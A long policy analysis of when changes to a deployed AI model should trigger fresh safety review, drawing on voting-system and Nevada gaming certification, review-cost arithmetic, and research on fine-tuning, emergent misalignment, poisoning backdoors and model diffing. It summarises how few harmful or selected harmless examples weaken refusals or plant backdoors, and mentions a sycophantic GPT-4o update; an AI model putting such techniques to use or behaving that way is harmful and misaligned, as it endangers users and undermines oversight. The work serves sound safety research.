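Relying on an old safety review after a change means predicting that the change didn't affect safety. Under the other rules, the person making that prediction usually works for the company that wants to release the changed model. Under a rule requiring review of every change, the FDA would at least have seen Olympus's redesigned duodenoscope before it went on sale.

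Auditors can also easily check whether anything has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A developer could record the hashes of a model's weights, system prompt, filter settings and tool permissions at approval. An auditor with access to the servers could later recompute the hashes and compare them. Customers can't do this through an ordinary interface, so they would have to trust the auditor.

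The strict rule makes most sense when the lightest form of review is cheap. The earlier formula for deciding when to review a change assumed that a review always catches the harm. If it catches only a share s of harmful changes, review is the cheaper course when

q > F / (F + sM),

where q is the probability that the change is harmful, F the cost of reviewing a harmless change and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a full review, and an automatic test suite costs a hundredth of a full review but catches only half of the harmful changes. With F = 0.01, M = 99 and s = 0.5, the suite is worth running on any change with more than about a 0.02 percent chance of being harmful, or one in 5,000. Few developers could be confident that a fine-tune is safer than that. For a full review that catches everything, the figure is still 1 percent, so the same argument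 does not justify a full review of every change.

Reviewing every change requires a definition of the configuration, which is difficult to write for an agent whose stored memory grows every day without any action by the developer. It also doesn't prevent gradual decline unless reviewers hold each version to a fixed limit.

### Varying the depth of review

A developer could run an automatic test suite on every change, add targeted evaluations for some, and reserve full reviews for a few, such as a new set of weights. The suite would cover refusals, dangerous capabilities and unauthorised actions by agents. The person making a change must not choose the tests or overrule a failure, because the change would then have no independent review.

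Reviewing every change moves the threshold from whether to review a change to how much to review it. Someone still has to assign each change to a level, and that decision again depends on words like "minor". But a mistake does less damage, because a change that wrongly gets only the automatic suite has still gone through some tests, and an outsider knows about it and can ask for more. Under a capability threshold, the same change might leave no record outside the team that made it.

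### Voting systems

The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems after accredited private laboratories have tested them. Some states don't require its certificate. Under the commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0*, a certificate covers only specific configurations of a system, and the manufacturer needs written approval for any later change to the system's hardware or software.

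Small changes, which the Election Assistance Commission has called "de minimis" and now also calls "minor", go through a shorter process. A minor change does not alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation, and has no "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect its performance and compliance. Minor software changes should also be limited to one component, leave the vote-counting logic alone and take a laboratory less than about 100 hours to check. The commission's records include a manufacturer's request to replace a discontinued server with the next model.

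The manufacturer has to explain to a laboratory why it considers a change minor. The laboratory makes its own determination and gives its reasons in writing, and the Election Assistance Commission makes the final decision. If either disagrees with the manufacturer, the change becomes a "modification" and needs more testing. The commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024), a draft revision, calls for full testing of the altered parts, regression tests on whatever else the change affects, and a check that the whole system still works together. If a manufacturer deploys an unapproved change, the commission can withdraw the certificate and suspend the company's registration.

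The Election Assistance Commission once used its shorter review process mainly for hardware, and it treated any change that needed laboratory testing as a modification, which required heavier review. *NOC 19-01* (2019) opened the shorter process to software and allowed some testing within it, because manufacturers had to respond faster to cyber threats. A laboratory and the commission still both had to agree.

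### Gambling machines

Nevada's rules are strictest for the software that decides bets. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires a manufacturer to get written approval from the board's chair before making any change to a gaming device's "control program". Control programs include the code that generates random numbers, works out who has won and pays the winners. The chair may also require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino, during which the manufacturer can't alter the device again without approval.

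New artwork, sound and animation are exempt unless players need them to understand the game. This is reasonable for a slot machine, whose graphics can be separate from the code that determines the result. But a language model's style and judgement come from the same weights. An exemption for style changes might have let OpenAI release its sycophantic GPT-4o update without review.

For related equipment, such as cashless betting and sports-book systems, the Nevada Gaming Control Board varies the depth of review. The board studied past submissions and found that most changes were low-risk or unrelated to its rules, according to GGB News' *What to Know About NV's ACES Initiative Regarding Technology Approval*. The board's *Approval Categories for Equipment and Systems (ACES) Initiative* (2023) then divided changes into three categories.

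| Category | Examples | Before release | Laboratory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database tuning, new interface graphics | Notice to the board, with a hash of each changed component | Within 180 days of the notice |
| 2 | Changes to loyalty schemes or regulated forms | Approval by the chair, usually intended to take five business days | Within 180 days of approval |
| 3 | New payment methods, changes to regulated reports | Laboratory inspection and approval by the chair | Before release |

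A Category 3 submission must also include inspection results for every smaller change since the last one, so small changes can't accumulate uninspected for long. But the manufacturer itself decides whether a change belongs in Category 1, and the strict rule is meant to remove that kind of decision. Classifying a more serious change as Category 1 is a violation, but the board may not discover it until the inspection, up to six months later. A casino can often still correct an accounting error by then, but an AI developer can't undo a cyberattack its model helped someone carry out, so even the lightest level of review for AI should include tests before release.

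### What reviewing 50 changes would cost

Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year and fully evaluates them one at a time. If each evaluation takes 20 business days, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code, a year's changes take 1,000 business days to evaluate, or about four years. If a change arrives every five business days, the fiftieth arrives on day 245 and its review ends on day 1,000, about three years later.

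Four teams working in parallel could keep up, but each change would still take a month to review. An approval covers one exact version, and by the time a change finishes its review, the developer has usually built several others on top of it. If that change fails, the other teams will have been testing versions that nobody will release.

Varying the depth of review makes the workload manageable. In this illustration, changes that need a deeper review also go through the lighter levels.

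| Level of review | Changes a year | Working days for each | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test suite | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Targeted evaluation | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Full review | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All levels | | | 140 |

One team could do this in a year of about 250 working days, with time left for five more full reviews. False alarms would use some of that time. If the suite contains 40 independent tests and each wrongly fails a harmless change 1 percent of the time, the chance that a harmless change sets off at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. About 13 of the 40 changes meant to get only the suite would then need a targeted evaluation, which adds 65 days.

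The money and time that review takes in voting and gambling also vary greatly with its depth. Manufacturers typically pay laboratories about $1 million to test a new voting system, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). A new system can undergo 6,000 to 8,000 tests, and one took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory work, about 60 times the limit for a minor software change. The commission received the first application under its newest standard in February 2023 and issued the first certificate in July 2025. Many states then do their own reviews of both new systems and updates, which may take weeks or months. The Nevada Gaming Control Board itself charges only $1,800 per component to review a modified gaming device, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions*, so delay is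 probably the greater burden there.

Reviews of minor changes can be much faster. In August 2026, the commission approved a software change to the ClearVote 2.5 voting system one day after the manufacturer submitted it, according to *CBG-CV25-9* (jle, 2026). The change activated a sensor that was already part of the certified hardware. The laboratory may have done its work before the submission, in which case the whole process took longer than a day.

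### Delayed fixes and larger releases

Critics object that a strict rule delays the changes that make a system safer. CDT (2019), a digital-rights group, told the Election Assistance Commission that certification had delayed critical security updates to voting systems by months or years. It also warned that attackers quickly study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. They can then exploit that flaw in voting systems still waiting for certification. CDT commented three months before the commission opened its shorter process to software, so the delays may have shortened since.

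Gambling companies have made similar complaints. At a public workshop reported in GGB News' *Nevada Regulators Hold Public Workshop*, the equipment maker John Acres said that field trials reveal flaws in all new products, and that each fix then takes four to twelve weeks because the Nevada Gaming Control Board must certify it. Acres had an interest in faster approvals, but the board evidently saw room for improvement too, since its *Gaming Lab Industry Notices* include a 2024 scheme to evaluate slot machine modifications in one day.

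A fix can be delayed for reasons other than certification. In June 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed flaws in the Dominion voting machines that Georgia used, and Dominion then wrote a software update. State officials said in 2023 that they would install it only after the 2024 election and had taken other precautions, according to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting system*. The state chose to wait, and a faster federal review would not have changed that.

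Strict rules can also encourage companies to save up changes for fewer, larger releases. Clear Ballot, which makes ClearVote, says a vendor can have only one federal certification campaign under test at a time, which gives vendors a reason to combine fixes in one submission. An AI developer that grouped its 50 changes into ten releases would need 200 days of full evaluation instead of 1,000. But if one change were ready each week, the first fix in each group would wait four weeks for the others and another four for the review. If a release failed, reviewers would have to work out which of its five changes, or which combination of them, was responsible.

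Defenders of the strict rule can reply that reviewers should test changes together anyway, since users will get them together and the harm may come from the combination, as with the GPT-4o update. Skipping review of a security update can also be risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. If a small fix can pass an automatic test suite in a day, the developer has little reason to hold it back for a larger release.

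The last reply is the most important, but it holds only if small changes qualify for the quick route. This is harder to arrange for AI models than for voting machines, because a fine-tune isn't confined to one part of a model and would rarely meet the Election Assistance Commission's condition that a minor change affect only one component. If reviewers instead give every fine-tune a targeted evaluation, 50 fine-tunes a year would take 300 working days, which is more than one team can do. How much work the strict rule requires therefore depends heavily on how well an automatic suite can detect side effects.

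### The four test cases

The hotfix for garbled dates would go through the automatic suite, no matter how small the change. This is an improvement on the compute and capability thresholds, which might let the hotfix through without anyone testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If every result matched the reviewed version's, the developer could release the hotfix after about a day. If the model refused fewer harmful requests, evaluators would investigate before any customer received the hotfix.

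People are already using the jailbreak that the safety patch is meant to block, so even a short review gives them more time to use it. The suite should test whether the patch blocks the attack and whether the model now refuses legitimate requests. A further five-day evaluation would leave the jailbreak usable for another week, so a developer would probably want an emergency exception. Without one, the strict rule serves this case worse than a compute threshold does, if the patch works as intended.

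The system prompt update voids the approval because the prompt is part of the configuration. Telling the agent to stop asking for confirmation changes how it operates and could make it less safe, so the update would not count as minor under the commission's definition, even though it is only a paragraph long. The agent would need at least a targeted evaluation of the actions it takes without asking. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same prompt would also void the approval, but the automatic suite would normally be enough.

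The distilled replacement's weights have a different hash, so the old approval doesn't cover them, even if the developer keeps the old name. A full review is appropriate because the developer has replaced the whole model. The chair of Nevada's Gaming Control Board can similarly decide that a modified gaming device is different enough to be treated as a new one.

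## Does the size of a fine-tune predict its effect on safety?

In experiments since 2023, the content of the data and the method of training have affected safety much more than the amount of training. These results mostly contradict the assumption behind a compute threshold, which exempts small fine-tunes on the grounds that a little training changes a model's behaviour only a little. More training often does more harm when the model, data set and training method stay the same, but a review threshold has to cover fine-tunes that differ in all three.

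### What size would have to predict

The size of a fine-tune can mean the compute it uses, the number of examples it trains on, or how far it moves the model's weights. A fine-tune's effect on safety is the change in how often the model behaves harmfully on the same tests before and after fine-tuning. Size would be a good basis for a review threshold if nearly all harmful fine-tunes were above some value and most harmless ones were below it.

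Even if large fine-tunes are more likely to be harmful than small ones, a rule that requires review only for large ones could miss most of the harmful fine-tunes. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 small fine-tunes, of which 2 percent are harmful, and 100 large ones, of which 10 percent are. The large ones are five times as likely to be harmful, but the rule would cover 10 harmful fine-tunes and miss 20.

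Researchers have mainly studied two ways a fine-tune can make a model less safe. It can make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads the model to give harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of tens of thousands of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the replies were. The share of replies graded most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from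 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2.

The same researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent, and training on 100 such examples raised it only to 91.8 percent. Alpaca has thousands of times as many examples as the set of ten, but training on it raised the share less than a third as much.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on varying amounts of harmless data, from 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples. Their two main methods were full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and adapter training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over two runs.

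| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Full fine-tuning on 50 times as much data did slightly less harm to safety. With adapters, more data did more harm, though far more in Llama than in Qwen. The loss of general knowledge followed the amount of data more closely. After full fine-tuning, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent with 100 examples and to 28.0 percent with 5,000, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A fall that large suggests the training settings were harsher than a careful developer would use.

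Fine-tuning on the same number of harmless examples can have very different effects on safety. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples chosen at random. Attacks on the model then succeeded 13 percent of the time. When the researchers instead chose 100 harmless examples that pushed the model in much the same direction as harmful ones would, attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Many of the chosen examples were lists and mathematics questions, which a person checking the data for harmful content would approve.

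Training settings account for some of these differences. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken it further. A compute threshold does not reflect the learning rate, because a large adjustment takes no more operations than a small one.

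### Emergent misalignment from a narrow task

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of answers were harmful for GPT-4o and about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1. The effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate teaching purpose.

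In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. The data sets had the same questions and the same number of examples, so their size could not have predicted which ones would cause misalignment.

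Wang and colleagues report that follow-up work by Turner and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment with a very small adapter, one of rank 1 on a single weight matrix. An adapter's size depends on its rank. For a 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter trains 10,000.

Drake and Eberstadt then found a case in which smaller adapters did more harm. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code and counted misaligned answers among 800 replies to eight unrelated questions. The rate was 10.4 percent at rank 1, 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same examples gave about 0.3 percent, even though it changed the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as much as the rank-1 adapter did.

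This pattern is far from universal. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, the insecure code had little effect at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time. Some of their results come from a single training run. Still, a rule that exempted adapters because they change fewer parameters would have exempted the more harmful fine-tunes on insecure code.

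The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who made 104 fine-tunes by training each of eight open models on 13 data sets. They used one set of adapter settings throughout and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before the fine-tune and r′ after it, they measured the shift as

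Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20 to 60 percent is half the largest possible increase, so it gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift across behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

All eight models were trained on the same examples, so compute rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which ranged from 4 billion to 70 billion. The rank correlation between parameter count and average shift was about −0.12, close to zero, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Capability loss may account for part of Ministral's high score, and the adapters may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, because its unusual design left much of the network untouched. Even so, the same training had very different effects on different models.

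### Effects that nobody can see in the data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, makes it less safe to exempt small fine-tunes from review because their examples look harmless. In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and have it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, and the student's preference for that animal increases too. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), misaligned behaviour can also pass between models in this way, and the effect is particularly strong when the two share a base model.

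If the distilled replacement starts from the same base model as the reviewed model, it could pick up faults that the reviewed model has but never shows openly in its outputs. This is less likely if the developer starts from a different base model.

The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method transferred a simple preference in only one of four models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) kept the student's training settings fixed and changed the teacher's training. Transfer varied widely, even though the student's fine-tune was the same size each time.

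Distillation can make a model less safe even when it is meant to make the model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's safe responses. This happened with both adapters and full fine-tuning, and the size of the effect depended on the model family.

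Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many malicious documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after the trigger, took hold at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

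The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. A developer who has been attacked does not know that number, only the total amount of training, which predicted very little of the harm.

### Why a small update can have a large effect

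The main explanation for these results is that the model already represents the harmful behaviour, and fine-tuning only makes it more prominent. Building the behaviour from nothing would probably take a lot of data. During pre-training, a language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, some of them malicious. It forms internal patterns, which researchers call personas, that correspond to these kinds of people. Strengthening a malicious persona makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, so training on examples of either can strengthen that persona, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects too.

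Wang and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature that became more active after the harmful fine-tunes also responded strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in one model, fine-tuning began to act on such patterns at the first step.

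Refusals seem to be fragile for a related reason. Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model still registered harmful requests internally, but this no longer led it to refuse. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe version into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the model's original preference for refusing.

The geometry of the weights helps explain why the distance they move is a poor guide. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of safe behaviour after a small weight change Δθ as

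loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is a matrix describing how sensitive that behaviour is to movement in each direction. In practice, a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. Suppose there is only one, with sensitivity λ, and the update moves a distance a along it. The loss is then about ½λa², whatever else the update does. An update of length 10 that moves 0.1 in the sensitive direction causes a loss of 0.005λ. An update of length 1 that moves 0.9 in that direction causes a loss of 0.405λ, which is 81 times as much.

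The persona account is incomplete, because knowing which pattern is involved is not yet enough for a developer to keep a fine-tune from strengthening it. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing a model away from the persona's direction while training it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 percent, apparently because training compensated for the push.

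Small updates can also greatly improve safety. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to restore refusals after a fine-tune on 100 harmless ones. A small safety patch may therefore be enough, but its size is not a reason to treat it as trivial.

### Where size does matter

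Some evidence supports size thresholds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that, for a given model and data set, misalignment usually rose as the model learned the training examples better. According to the theory of Springer and colleagues, under certain conditions the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time raises the minimum loss of safety 16-fold. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless data as a cumulative drift of the weights in unsafe directions.

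Harmful data often has less effect when a developer mixes it with good data. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share with bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the coding data before it appeared. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. But in the persona-subspace study, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics made its effect stronger.

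Compute also has a better record of predicting capability. Developers plan large training runs using scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's average error on text from its size and the amount of training data. These curves work partly because the data remains a broad mix of text as the run grows. Fine-tunes differ mainly in what they teach, so we have less reason to expect one curve to fit them all.

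A very large training run that left safety unchanged would also be strong evidence that size doesn't predict a fine-tune's effect on safety. The closest experiments described here used only a few thousand examples. In one, GPT-4o stayed aligned after training on 6,000 correct answers. These experiments don't show whether a run a hundred times longer is usually riskier. It may well be, since the model has more chances to drift.

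A developer could still use size within a single, well-tested procedure. If it always trains the same model with the same kind of adapter on one type of checked data, it can measure how much training weakens refusals and set a limit below that amount. It would need to measure again after changing the model or the method. A regulator's threshold has to cover every developer and every procedure, so it can't rely on such measurements.

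The engineers should check refusals first when they review the hotfix for garbled dates. Its few thousand examples are correct, but ordinary, correct data weakened refusals in several models, sometimes after 100 examples. Broad misalignment seems less likely, because correct answers did not cause it in OpenAI's experiments.

### Predicting harm from the training data

Several research groups now try to predict harm from how training examples change a model. Reddy and colleagues use each example's gradient, which is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. They score an example by how closely its gradient matches that of a known unsafe answer. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, took about an hour on eight H100 chips. Removing the 20 percent with the worst scores cut the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22 percent, and the models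 mostly kept their abilities.

The method did less well at explaining emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared Betley's insecure code with matching secure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 percent of the time in a fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4 percent of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 percent. The test also used harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned, so it shows that the damage can be traced back to the data. A review threshold would have to rely on a prediction made before training.

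Springer and colleagues propose a score that a developer can calculate after training but before running any safety tests. It measures how much the weight change overlaps with the safety-sensitive directions. In two small models and seven data sets, it separated most of the dangerous full fine-tunes from the harmless ones, but it did not clearly work for adapters. This is a serious limitation, because adapters are common and take little compute to train. Drake and Eberstadt estimated how much a persona would help a model fit each of four harmful data sets. Their estimates ranked the four correctly by harm, which a random ordering would do one time in 24.

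The effect of a fine-tune can also depend on which examples it uses and how they are formatted. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20 percent of the harmful examples from a data set lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting the training prompts in a different format, with the same content, could also change the strength of the effect. Counting examples or operations would not detect either difference.

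None of these methods is ready to be the only basis for deciding whether a fine-tune can skip review, but they could already help a developer choose which data to inspect and which small fine-tunes to test more thoroughly.

### A data set that would settle the question

No public dataset records both size and change in safety for a large number of fine-tunes, and the existing studies are hard to combine. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers usually run each experiment once, with their own settings, and that they disagree even about whether more passes through the data do more harm. Domingues and colleagues used consistent settings and tests for their 104 fine-tunes, but they did not vary the amount of training, and they ran each combination once. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measures 14 small public models, including both fine-tunes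 and the versions they came from. These models were chosen to be varied and well documented, so the sample can't show how common harm is among fine-tunes in general.

A better study would fine-tune several models on harmless, mixed and harmful data, using 100 to 100,000 examples and both adapters and full fine-tuning, and would repeat every run. Four models, six data sets, five amounts of data, two methods and three runs of each combination would make 720 fine-tunes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that each misaligning fine-tune took 20 to 75 minutes on one chip, about as long as the hotfix in the earlier compute calculation. At 75 minutes each, 720 would take 900 chip-hours. The largest runs would take much longer, and testing would add to the cost, but a major developer could easily afford it.

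The study should report several kinds of behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight questions usually used to detect emergent misalignment. In 68 percent of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. If the study recorded only one overall score, size might seem unrelated to harm because the score did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

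Researchers could use these results to calculate how much of the variation in harm is explained by the size of a fine-tune, and how much more is explained by adding the data, method and model. They could also count the harmful fine-tunes that fall below any proposed size threshold. But a designed experiment cannot show how often real updates do harm. To estimate that, researchers would need developers to publish the size and the before-and-after safety results of their fine-tunes, including the ones they decided not to release.

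The number of fine-tunes needed is not large. Suppose a developer wants to exempt small fine-tunes only if fewer than 1 percent of them are harmful, the limit from the earlier cost example. To be 95 percent confident of that, the developer would need to thoroughly test about 300 representative small fine-tunes and find none harmful.

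## Can the difference between two model versions be measured well enough?

The size of a fine-tune doesn't reliably predict its effect, so a developer could try to measure the effect directly. Under a divergence threshold, evaluators compare each new version with the last reviewed one and order a safety review when the measured difference exceeds a set value. With today's measures, evaluators can usually detect that a model has changed, and they can often describe large changes in its everyday behaviour. They are much worse at finding rare changes and at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

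Programmers review an update by reading the lines that changed, not the whole program. According to GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, the proposal to do the same for AI models came from an article on the views of the researcher Chris Olah, and Anthropic's interpretability team popularised it.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider using behavioural change to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act. They say evaluators can either compare the versions' capability profiles or answers to individual questions, or rely on proxies such as compute and data. The European Commission (2025) reports that the series containing this study informed its guidelines on general-purpose models. Those guidelines use a proxy,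 the one-third compute rule.

### Comparing scores and probabilities

The simplest measure is the difference between two test scores. If the reviewed version answers a share p₁ of n harmful requests and the new version answers a share p₂, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change is about

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Suppose the reviewed version answers 20 of 1,000 requests and the new one answers 30. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so the increase could be due to chance. With 10,000 requests and the same rates, the interval is a rise of 0.6 to 1.4 points. Evaluators can also narrow the interval by checking which requests changed outcome. If the new version answers the same 20 requests as the old one plus 10 more, the interval with 1,000 requests is a rise of 0.4 to 1.6 points.

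Scores reveal only changes in behaviour that someone decided to test. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more general, because it compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

Here Q(x) is the probability of token x in the reviewed version and P(x) its probability in the new one. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure". If the chance of "Sure" rises from 2 to 10 percent, the divergence is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02), or about 0.084. The table compares this with two harmless changes.

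| Change | Reviewed version | New version | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model complies more often | "Sorry" 98%, "Sure" 2% | "Sorry" 90%, "Sure" 10% | 0.084 |
| A patch makes it comply less often | "Sorry" 90%, "Sure" 10% | "Sorry" 98%, "Sure" 2% | 0.051 |
| It words its refusals differently | "Sorry" 50%, "Unfortunately" 50% | "Sorry" 90%, "Unfortunately" 10% | 0.368 |

The new wording produces more than four times as much divergence as the fivefold rise in compliance. The same thing happens with real models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used KL divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and these mostly reflected formatting.

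KL divergence also makes it riskier to compare each version only with the one before. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from 10 to 20 percent in ten equal steps, each step has a divergence of at most about 0.0005, but the divergence between the first and last versions is 0.044, about eleven times the sum of the steps.

### Testing samples of answers

An outside auditor can usually see only a model's answers, not its probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that works with answers alone. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models several times and counts the positions where each pair of answers has the same token. If answers from the same model match each other more closely than answers from different models, the models probably differ. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two models' groups to see how large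 a gap chance alone would produce.

Using 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt from each model, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

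Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The size of the difference was only a moderate guide to quality, accounting for about 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a coding test.

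With enough samples, a test for any difference between two versions of a model would flag almost every update, so a review threshold must allow for some change. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) propose a test that does this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They imagine a regulator who has certified a model and later wants to check, through an ordinary interface, that its behaviour is still close to the certified version's.

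The regulator scores both models' answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ and bets on the next scores, starting with a stake of 1. If the real difference is within the tolerance, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The regulator can check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5 percent.

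Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small steps. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered version of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time. That is few enough samples to run the test on every update, but the regulator needs a way to score the behaviour. Richter and colleagues note that researchers still lack good measures for some of the most important behaviours, such as deception.

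### Automated searches for differences

Newer methods use language models to look for changes that nobody thought to measure. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers grouped these differences into general hypotheses, which they checked on 500 new prompts.

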